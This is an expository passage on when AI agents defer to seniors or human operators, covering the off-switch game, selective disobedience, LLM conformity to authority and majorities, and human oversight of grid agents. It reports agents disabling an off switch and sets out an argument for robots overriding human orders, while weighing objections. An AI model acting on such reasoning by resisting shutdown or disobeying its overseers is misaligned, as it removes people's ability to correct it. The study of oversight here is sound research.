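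A designer can also combine the triggers. The junior can ask whenever it detects a problem, while an external rule forces a request at points where past juniors have often failed without asking. This is better at preventing missed requests than needless ones, so it suits systems where a failure does far more harm than a request for help.

### Reading the logs

The number of requests alone doesn't show whether a junior asks well, since ARIA and random asking had similar totals. For each decision, the log needs to record the junior's estimate of p, its proposed action, any request, the senior policy's answer and the outcome.

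Failures with no earlier request for help are a sign that the junior asks too little, as are first requests that come so late that the senior policy has to undo the junior's work. If the senior policy responds to requests by doing what the junior had already proposed, the junior is asking too often. The advisor tool's usage record lists each call to the adviser with its token count, so a designer can compare the calls and their token use with the results of each task.

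The decisions the junior makes without asking also provide a check on its risk estimates. If it made 1,000 decisions alone and put the risk of each at 4%, about 40 should have failed. If 120 failed, the junior is as overconfident as in the first example, and deciding alone has cost about 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 more than asking would have.

It is harder to judge whether the junior needed help when it did ask, because the log does not show what would have happened without help. In a simulator, the designer can return to each request and let the junior continue alone. If the junior usually succeeds, it probably asks too often. On a real system, the designer may have to compare the junior's proposals with the senior policy's answers, which shows how often they disagreed but not which of them was right.

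## When a junior should follow its senior, and when that fails

A junior that receives advice or a correction still has to decide whether to follow it. In theory, it should do so when the senior is less likely than the junior to be wrong. But language-model agents often follow one another for other reasons, and senior agents have failings of their own.

### The off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a junior has reason to let a senior stop it. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what the human values. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

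- carry out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
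| Wait for a senior that never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a senior that errs at rate e | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 | 6 − 10e |

A perfect senior's veto adds 4 because it blocks the action only when it would do harm. If the senior errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting alone, and above that rate the junior does better without the senior. If the senior decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to a lightning strike because it carries no information about the action.

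The same calculation works for other probabilities. If the gain and the loss are equal and the action is good with probability p, where p is above 0.5, waiting pays when

e < 1 − p

If the deferral rule sets no penalty for asking the senior, the junior should follow the senior whenever the senior would be wrong less often than the junior.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

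probability of allowing the action = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

U is the action's value to the human, and β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is 5, the human wrongly allows an action with U = −2 about 40% of the time, but one with U = −10 only 12% of the time. A senior like this can make many mistakes and still be worth obeying, because it is less likely to allow an action that would do more harm.

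For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is 0, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses something whenever an imperfect human might overrule it. This makes an overconfident junior hard to correct.

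Making the junior doubt everything does not solve this. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because too much certainty gives the robot less reason to accept being switched off by an irrational human, and too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to be useful.

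The argument depends on the junior having the same goal as the senior. The agents that disabled an off switch in Langlois and Everitt's test were pursuing a fixed reward, so being stopped could only reduce their reward. The argument also assumes that the senior's response is the junior's only source of information about the action. If the junior could learn the action's value another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

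### The case for selective disobedience

In the off-switch game, the senior can only allow or forbid what the junior proposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that may disobey. The human knows their own preferences but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates those preferences from all the orders so far and chooses the action that best fits its estimate.

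The best robot of this kind provably never does worse, on average, than one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the human always gives the best order. The advantage comes from pooling many orders, which makes an occasional slip stand out. Suppose an operator has chosen the switching action that leaves the most spare capacity 30 times in a row and then orders one that leaves almost none. A junior that has learned the pattern can correct the slip, which an obedient junior would carry out.

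In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot's advantage grew as it saw more orders. Its obedience also fell, until it followed only the orders that were best. A more error-prone human left more room for improvement but also taught the robot more slowly.

This requires the robot to know which features of an action the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those features from the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still gained from occasionally disobeying.

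Suppose a grid operator orders a line to stay out of service while neighbouring lines approach their capacity. A junior that considers only line loadings would treat the order as a mistake and reconnect the line. But if a repair crew is working on the line, the order was right for a reason that the junior's model can't represent.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the robot's preference model. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. It also fits its model to each of these orders separately and checks whether the fitted preferences would have produced that order. A complete model can be fitted to almost any single order, so frequent failures suggest that a feature is missing. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

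The main objection to selective disobedience is that it weakens oversight even if it raises the average result. A senior most needs to correct a junior whose model is wrong, and that junior is especially likely to reject the correction. The simulations with missing features support this point. The senior also can't tell from a refusal whether the junior has spotted a mistake or misunderstood the goal. Milli and colleagues themselves conclude that designers should favour obedience until the models are better.

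The objection is weaker if the junior may decline an order to act but must always obey an order to stop. Even that rule needs a competent senior. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But the designer can give the switch to a parent instead, so the car does not have to decide for itself when to obey.

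### Authority labels

In both models, the junior takes into account how reliable the senior is. Language-model agents often respond instead to signs of authority or to how many agents agree.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents and changed only features of how the agents interacted, such as authority cues, while keeping their roles, prompts and goals the same. After an authority cue appeared, agents later in the chain consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. In group discussions, the majority often prevailed even when the moderator agent had initially opposed it.

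*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of authority have the most influence. Two agents discussed for 12 turns which of two texts was better. One had the role "General Public" and the other had one of nine authoritative roles. The researchers recorded how often the General Public agent's choice matched the authority's first-turn choice. The table shows how many percentage points this agreement rose between the first and fourth turns, averaged over the three roles of each kind. FairEval and Topical-Chat are the two sets of texts.

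| Kind of authority | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rank (judge, foreman, management) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise (specialist, expert, attorney) | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and respect are more persuasive than formal rank. Their results support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, whose agreement rose by similar amounts for all three kinds of authority. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the authority in most cases from the start, which left less room for differences to appear.

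A rise in agreement is also weak evidence of deference, because ordinary agents without titles converge too. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues reused a conversation between two ordinary agents word for word and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o and FairEval, agreement between the two ordinary agents rose by 7.5 points from the first turn to the fourth, about as much as it had with experts.

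The label had a clearer effect on the agent that carried it. Two ordinary GPT-4o agents agreed at the outset in 91% of cases, but in only 54% when the second agent was called a judge. An agent with a title seems to keep its own view while one without a title adapts to its partner, so a senior can prevail by not changing its answer. The tasks had no correct answer, so these results show which agent changed its answer but not whether the change was a mistake.

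### Agreement among peers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers, who gave no reasons.

| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
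|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues found that peers who were unanimously wrong raised harmful changes by 47.3 points compared with mixed peers, while peers who were unanimously right raised useful changes by only 18.8 points. They conclude that peers who agree mislead models more easily than they correct them.

Part of this gap comes from the design. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimous therefore added three votes for the right answer but five for a single wrong one. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues note.

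Their results also allow a fairer comparison. On questions the models had first got wrong, they followed unanimous peers about equally often whether the peers were wrong or right. The models switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time when all six agreed on the right one.

This lack of discrimination is enough to do harm when the junior is usually right. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone. At the measured rates, unanimous wrong peers would make it change about 50 of those answers to wrong ones, while unanimous right peers would correct only about 10 of the other 20. The peers would have to be right about 83% of the time to do more good than harm. This threshold is close to that of the off-switch rule, which requires a senior to be more accurate than the junior. The calculation assumes that the peers'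 mistakes are unrelated to the junior's, but similar models may well fail on the same questions.

The averages also hide large differences between models. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers, while Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4%. But Gemma also corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when all the peers agreed on the right one.

Authority labels had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6%. When the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models moved towards the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often if it was right and 28 points more often if it was wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so the titled peers also went from a minority to a majority, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the titles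 from that of the votes.

### When stronger authority makes no difference

Whether an authority is present may matter more than how strong it is. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran 100 discussions in which groups of 20 agents discussed a policy or social norm, such as a rule about returning to the office. Instructions gave 16 of the agents a private objection to the policy. The policy's backing ranged over five levels, from a few casual remarks by peers to an order from the highest authority.

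Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the objecting agents conformed in public, meaning their statements were neutral or supportive. Average conformity ranged from 80% to 88% across the five levels of authority, with no steady trend, and was highest at the weakest level. A test on all the data found a statistically significant difference between levels (p = 0.005), but separate tests found none for six of the eight models.

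This is evidence against a simple rule that stronger authority produces more obedience. But each level had its own 20 scenarios, so differences in how sensitive the requests were could have hidden an effect of authority. Running each scenario at all five levels would be a better test.

The prompts also told the objecting agents to fit in and described the policy as popular. Without either instruction, conformity was still between 52% and 92%, so the prompts explain only part of it.

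These studies suggest that rank matters less than visible agreement. Agents in YS's groups could read one another's supportive comments at every level of authority, and agreement mattered more than titles in Qu and colleagues' experiment. An authority may have more influence in a chain like those of Huang, Jiang and colleagues because no other agent contradicts it.

### How senior agents use their juniors' work

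The off-switch argument depends on a reliable senior. When the senior is a language model that makes a decision from other agents' reports, its reliability depends partly on how it handles them. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three duties by changing one feature of the juniors' material and keeping the rest of the case the same.

- **Weighing:** Agents decided whether to accept 118 papers submitted to an AI conference. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one specific review argued for it.
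- **Checking:** An agent ruled on 120 cases from the US Supreme Court. One side's lawyer misstated a fact about the case's history, while the official record in the file was correct.
- **Relaying:** An agent wrote reports for 120 inquiries by committees of the UK parliament. Two witnesses each made a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample.

The table gives the average failure rate and, in brackets, the range across models.

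| Failure | Role and task only | Duties also stated |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the vague majority | 48% (20–71%) | 28% (19–36%) |
| Cited a claim without either limitation | 47% (20–65%) | 33% (20–61%) |

The planted error was much less of a problem, appearing as fact in only 2.9% of rulings across both sets of instructions. The agents may have checked the record or already known these published cases.

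Agents sided with the majority only partly because of the reviews. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The reviews added nothing for Claude Opus 5 but 47 points for another model, GLM-5.3. In a smaller test with four models, agents sided with a vague majority in 28% of cases when it was two to one, 53% when it was three to one and 62% when it was four to one. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the results, so the agents were responding to the text.

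Adding another senior provided little protection. An area chair agent made a recommendation, and a program chair agent read the same material and made the final decision. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when it was instructed to override recommendations based only on counting votes, it agreed in 891 of 939.

The figures for lost limitations are imprecise. Three human readers labelled a sample of the reports, and their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%. The majority label gave 47%, the same as the automatic scoring. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models and prompts than for estimating how often limitations are lost.

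The agents usually opened every file, so skipped reading does not fully explain the failures. Xie and colleagues did not run a comparison without a hierarchy, and an agent that summarises documents for its own use might drop the same limitations. General ability did not guarantee that a model would perform the three duties well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index but last on the combined score for the duties when the instructions did not state them.

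### Facts lost between agents

The senior agents in that study could read the original material, but a coordinator that receives only its juniors' reports can't recover what the reports leave out. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, compared three ways of organising anti-money-laundering checks on bank customers. In the first, one agent handled the whole case. In the second, three agents worked in sequence and passed on written summaries. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to subagents and saw only their reports.

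The table covers facts that had to pass through two handoffs in the divided arrangements to reach the agent that needed them.

| Arrangement | Facts lost, Qwen2.5-32B | Facts lost, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Three agents in sequence | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

A single agent makes no handoffs, so its count of facts lost in them is always zero. With Qwen, the coordinator's team discovered 26 facts to the single agent's 16, but only four of the team's facts made it through the handoffs. The stronger model lost few facts, which suggests that better summaries can prevent much of the loss.

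Lost facts led to opposite mistakes. In one task, a subagent learned of a company's hidden owner but left the owner out of its report, so nobody screened that person. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, such as a senior official. The customer's birth date and nationality showed that they were different people, but those details got lost and the coordinator escalated a harmless case. A coordinator that escalates whenever it is unsure would fix the first mistake but make the second more common.

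Li and Wang conclude that dividing the work makes agents comply less with policy. Their evidence shows how this could happen, but not that overall compliance fell. Agents met all the requirements in only 8 of 596 episodes across the three arrangements, including very few with a single agent. The program that judged whether a fact survived a handoff looked for set markers, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost.

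### Remedies and their costs

Recording the junior's own judgement before it sees the senior's, as is commonly proposed, does not by itself protect the junior. In Qu and colleagues' study, every model first answered alone and could still see that answer, yet unanimous wrong peers overturned most of the right answers. The study had no condition without the first answer, so it can't show whether answering first helped at all.

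The record is more useful to the rest of the system, which can compare the junior's first answer with its final one and order a check if they differ. The agents in YS often hid their objections in public, so agreement after a discussion may not show what each agent would have concluded alone. This takes one extra answer per decision, plus the checks. Even with mixed peers, the models changed about a third of their answers, so checking every change would require many checks.

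Revealing the private judgements to the whole group has less predictable effects. YS had one agent speak against the policy and counted how often open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. With GPT-4o, opposition rose this much in 48% of discussions after a simple objection, in 64% when the speaker mentioned that several others privately agreed, and in only 25% when the speaker reported a poll in which 80% opposed the policy. The model Kimi-K2.7 did not respond to any of the three statements.

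Instructions take fewer resources, but they can also make models reject useful corrections. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the harm done by unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also made the models less likely to accept a right answer. Asking them to reconsider at the end reduced the same harm to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers that unanimous right peers corrected fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Stating a senior agent's duties had a similar side effect, lowering agreement with a specific majority from 99% to 91% when that majority supported the conference's real decision.

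Checking claims against evidence is more selective because it can reject wrong corrections and still accept right ones. Qu and colleagues recommend treating other agents' answers as claims to verify, and the low rate of planted errors in the court rulings suggests that this can work when the record is available. On the grid, a junior and senior that disagree can simulate both actions. Checking takes time, though, and it doesn't help when no record or simulator can settle the question, such as whether a paper deserves to be published.

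Qu and colleagues also advise designers to give an agent extra weight only if its past accuracy justifies it, whatever its title. This brings the system closer to the off-switch rule, because the junior's deference depends on the senior's error rate. The designer needs enough decisions with known outcomes to estimate that rate, and must estimate it again when the model or the task changes.

To keep facts from getting lost between agents, Li and Wang suggest structured handoffs that specify what each report must contain, but they did not test this. Such handoffs can protect only the facts that their designer thought to include. The senior can instead read the original files, but Xie and colleagues' agents had that access and still left out limitations. Their model calls cost about $3,000 for some 12,400 episodes, or roughly 24 cents each, which is affordable for a court ruling but not for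 a decision that an agent makes thousands of times a day. Keeping the whole case with one agent avoids handoffs but gives up the coordinator's more thorough search.

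## Human operators above the agents

A program acting as the senior policy can check every proposal at any hour, but a person can study only a few problems at once and needs time to understand a situation before acting. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways human supervision can fail. An agent that raises too many alarms uses up the operator's attention. An agent that almost never needs help leaves the operator unaware of what is happening on the grid, so when the agent fails, the operator may not know what the problem is or where it started.

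### Alarms on a budget

Their paper reports on the 2021 grid competition, which used the 36-substation grid with an opponent that disconnected a line about once a day. Agents ran the grid for 24 test weeks and had to warn an imaginary operator before they lost control. With each alarm, the agent named one of three regions as at risk.

The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 units. An alarm uses 1 unit, and the agent can't raise one without enough budget. The budget recovers at 1.5 units a day, so it takes 16 hours to make up for one alarm.

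The alarm score for a week depends on how the week ends:

- If the grid survives, the agent gets 100 points.
- If the grid fails without a valid alarm, the agent loses 200 points.
- If the grid fails after a valid alarm, the agent gets between 0 and 100 points.

A valid alarm comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The ideal lead time is 35 minutes, which would let the operator study the problem without having to watch for it all day. The published formula is

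alarm score = 100 × (1 − |lead time − 35| ÷ 25) × region factor

The region factor is 1 if the alarm was for the right region and 0.67 if it wasn't. If several alarms were valid, the best one counts. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the score for operating the grid makes up the other 70%.

The published results don't match this formula. For example, an alarm 45 minutes before a failure earned 56 points, but the formula gives 60 for the right region and 40 for the wrong one. All nine scores that the two best agents earned for valid alarms fit a version that squares the fraction:

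alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((lead time − 35) ÷ 25)²) × region factor

If the organisers used this version, only one of the nine alarms named the right region.

### The price of a false, late or missing alarm

Suppose the grid will fail at 18:00 and the agent can't prevent it. At 10:00, the agent has 1.2 units of attention left.

| What the agent does (invented episode) | Published formula | Squared version |
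|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 17:25, right region | 100 | 100 |
| Alarm at 17:25, wrong region | 67 | 67 |
| Alarm at 17:40, right region | 40 | 64 |
| Alarm at 17:55, right region | −200 | −200 |
| No alarm | −200 | −200 |
| False alarm at 10:00, then none | −200 | −200 |

In the last row, a line becomes slightly overloaded at 10:00. The agent raises an alarm and then solves the problem itself. Its alarm budget falls to 0.2 and recovers only to about 0.66 by 17:25, so it can't raise an alarm when one is needed. The false alarm leaves the agent 300 points below the best outcome, which lowers the week's total score by 90 points and the average for the 24 weeks by 3.75.

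With a full budget of 3, the same false alarm would have done no harm. The deferral rule applies a fixed penalty to each request, but under a budget the right penalty also depends on how soon the agent will need help again.

The scoring is more lenient on false alarms than a real operator would be, because an agent earns 100 points for any week the grid survives, however many alarms it raised. It may also penalize late alarms too heavily, since an operator with five minutes left could still do something useful. More importantly, no operator responds to the alarms in the simulation, so the competition tests whether an agent can predict its own failures but not whether a person could prevent them.

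### What the best agents did

| Agent | Total score | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The alarm score partly measures how well an agent runs the grid, because every week survived earns full marks. The share of failures that an agent predicted is a better measure of its alarms. The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four.

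The winner and the runner-up both relied mostly on hand-written rules. The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve the overload. The runner-up used rules that checked for overloads and disconnected lines. It also used a learned model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate, which added a few points in validation.

The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and had less than one unit of budget 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In two weeks that both agents failed, their last alarms came at about the right time, but Marot and colleagues attributed this partly to luck, because the agents had run out of budget by then and would probably have raised more alarms otherwise.

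Marot and colleagues also added two simple alarm rules to an agent that does nothing and to an expert agent that simulates its actions. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, so each had 24 failures to predict.

| Alarm rule | Failures predicted, do-nothing agent | Failures predicted, expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| The same, or a simulated line loss would cause a large overload | 21 | 13 |

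The rules worked better for the do-nothing agent because an unrepaired overload usually leads to a failure. The expert agent repaired many of the overloads, so the same rules wasted its budget on false alarms. The failures it couldn't prevent were also harder to foresee. A more capable agent can therefore need a better alarm. The winner's rule was a step towards one because it took into account what the agent could still fix. Marot and colleagues expect learned alarms to do better, but the runner-up's model added only a few points, which is weak support for this.

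### Tasks instead of alarms

When an alarm gives a time and a region, the operator must still find out what is wrong and decide what to do. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) say that operators already follow dozens of screens and have to connect the alarms from separate programs themselves. They propose an assistant that gathers this information into a list of tasks on one screen, an approach they call hypervision.

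A task describes the problem, its priority and the time left to deal with it. It comes with related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. After the operator decides, the assistant stores the decision with the task. Operators can add tasks, change their order and pass them to colleagues.

One of their examples shows why the order matters. At 7:00, forecasts show a possible problem in area 1 at about 9:00 and another in area 2 at about 8:30. Area 1 has three remedies that would work after the problem appears. Area 2 has only one remedy, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes to work in time.

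Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the last time to decide as

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If the remedy in area 2 takes 85 minutes, the operator must decide by 7:05. If switching in area 1 takes 5 minutes, the operator can wait until 8:55 to decide on it, and a new forecast at 8:00 may show that the problem is gone. The list should therefore put area 2 first, even if the overload in area 1 looks worse. The operator still has to judge whether a forecast made 90 minutes ahead is reliable enough to justify acting, and whether the remedy would weaken area 1.

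A task list can also hide problems. If the assistant fails to create a task, an operator who watches only the list will miss the problem, just as a coordinator that sees only its juniors' reports misses whatever they leave out. Marot, Rozier and colleagues want operators to be able to edit the list, partly so they can correct bias in how the assistant prioritizes tasks. To do this, operators need access to the underlying data and enough time to look at it.

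They recommend starting with routine, time-consuming tasks, where operators can learn how far to trust the assistant before they need it in an emergency. They also want the assistant to report how the grid changed after each decision, because operators often get little feedback on the effects of their actions.

### An experiment with reinforcement-learning advice

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested a recommendation system on 47 students in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The students had limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Each dealt with three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a temperature-control failure that set off a flood of alarms.

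Both groups had on-screen procedures for every alarm, and one group also had a box with suggestions. A model built from expert knowledge identified the likely cause and the relevant step of the procedure, sometimes before an alarm sounded. If the step required an exact setting, such as a flow rate, a reinforcement learning agent suggested one. The box showed this setting only if it fell within the expert model's range, and otherwise showed the range alone.

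The researchers collected plant logs, eye-tracking and smartwatch data, and questionnaires on workload and situational awareness. Situational awareness is how well a person understands what the system is doing and what may happen next.

| Measure | Group with suggestions, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Recovery of the plant and severity of the consequences | About the same |
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
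| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Agreement with the written procedure | Higher |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |

If the groups were otherwise alike, the suggestions helped people work faster and with less effort but reduced their understanding of what was happening, and had little effect on the plant's final state.

However, the evidence is tentative. Abbas and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and compare group averages in a plot, so chance could explain some of the differences. The stated group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48 instead of 47. They also report better overall performance for the group without suggestions in the results section, but for the group with suggestions in the discussion. They conclude that the system increased situational awareness, which contradicts their comparison between the groups.

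Part of the confusion may come from treating correlations as effects. Among the students who had suggestions, those who followed them more closely recovered faster and had higher situational awareness. This doesn't show that following the advice improved their awareness. Students who understood the plant may have found the advice easier to carry out, and students who were losing control may have been unable to keep up with settings that changed from moment to moment. The comparison between students with and without suggestions is better evidence about the effect of having advice, and it suggests the opposite.

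Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues with 32 graduate students. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. These participants were students too, and experienced operators might gain less from advice or notice more of its mistakes.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Lower situational awareness is a warning sign of over-reliance, which means accepting advice more often than its quality justifies. The eye-tracking data are consistent with over-reliance: during a critical alarm, students who received suggestions looked mainly at them instead of the procedures. But Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as optimal, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the students would have noticed a bad suggestion. Language-model agents often follow a majority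 whether it is right or wrong, and people may come to follow a usually reliable assistant in the same way.

A direct test would deliberately include some wrong advice. Suppose operators in a simulator receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. They accept 171 of the 180 correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They have accepted 60% of the wrong advice, but the overall acceptance rate of 91.5% hides this. A second group should handle the same 20 cases without advice. If that group chooses a harmful action in only 10% of them, the wrong advice has made a harmful action six times as likely.

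Loss of skill is harder to study because it may take months or years to appear. Students who use an assistant for less than an hour have little skill to lose. Marot, Rozier and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' knowledge of their grid, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. They draw on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argues that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. The argument is convincing, but they don't measure how large the effect is in grid control rooms.

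Operators might come to depend on an assistant, in a loose parallel to the grid agents that came to depend on a fixed rule. A grid company could check for this by testing operators without the assistant, both before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards, and comparing them with colleagues who don't use it. Regular manual problem-solving, which Marot, Rozier and colleagues recommend, could also help operators keep their skills.

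### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is the main European attempt to build and test such assistants. The project began in October 2023 and runs until March 2027, with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, and it covers three kinds of work:

- In power grids, an assistant recommends actions to relieve overloaded lines.
- On railways, it helps to reschedule trains after a disruption.
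- In air traffic management, it suggests when to split or merge sectors of airspace, which supervisors now decide without an integrated support system.

According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS report on the project up to September 2025, the partners have built a hypervision tool of the kind described above. They have also improved the simulators Grid2Op, Flatland (for railways) and BlueSky (for air traffic). Some of their learned agents estimate how uncertain they are. For evaluation, the partners defined 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures, and wrote programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

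*AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, describes how the components fit together on one platform. One component predicts failures of the AI agent, which continues the work on alarms from the 2021 competition. The partners had tested the components within the project and planned to integrate them on a machine at RTE in April 2026.

The tests with operators are much less advanced than the software. Grid, rail and air traffic companies helped define the use cases, and the project has protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. But neither CORDIS nor Bessa reports results from working operators who used the finished system. These accounts provide no evidence that it improves operators' decisions, or that operators can detect its mistakes and keep their skills. The integration at RTE may have made such trials possible later in 2026.

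### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

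Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including those in critical infrastructure. The rules will cover systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is less clear. A grid company could therefore install an assistant before December 2027 and remain outside these rules until it significantly redesigns the system.

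Not every grid assistant will count as high-risk. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, AI used in electricity supply is high-risk only if the provider intends it as a safety component and it meets further conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. But a system can be high-risk even when a person is involved, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. An assistant that only gives advice may therefore still be high-risk if the advice serves a safety function.

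The three areas of AI4REALNET also fall under different rules. According to Mondaq, the Act has limited direct application to AI in rail and civil aviation products and relies on the laws of each sector.

Meeting the formal duty doesn't ensure effective oversight. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how well people can oversee such systems in practice. An operator who has a stop button but only two minutes to decide and no recent practice may have the authority to override the assistant but be unable to judge whether to use it.

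### An acceptance procedure

Marot, Rozier and colleagues found no standard protocol for testing AI assistants. AI4REALNET's scenarios and measures can supply much of the content for one, but a grid company also needs to decide how an agent gains and loses authority. A cautious procedure would have five steps, each with more at stake than the last.

| Step | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| 1. Closed-loop tests over many seeds | Versions of the agent and simulator; scenario and seed; every observation, proposal and executed action; cause of each failure |
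| 2. Tests with the operator absent or wrong | Time of each alarm; time left to decide; the operator's reply; the action carried out; the result with a correct reply |
| 3. Operation in parallel, without authority | Time-stamped proposals; the operator's own decisions; simulated results of both; faulty or missing data; alarms per shift |
| 4. Limited authority | Who approved each action and how quickly; overrides and the reasons for them; operators' results in manual tests |
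| 5. Withdrawal | The condition that triggered it; the state of the grid; time taken to return to manual control; changes made before any restart |

The closed-loop tests need many seeds because scores vary so much from seed to seed. They also need many runs to show that blackouts are rare. If an agent completes n independent weeks without a blackout, the 95% upper limit on its weekly failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so after 300 such weeks the true rate could still be 1%, or about one blackout every two years. The engineers should set the pass mark before testing and compare the agent with greedy search and current practice, since an agent can score well just because the scenarios are easy.

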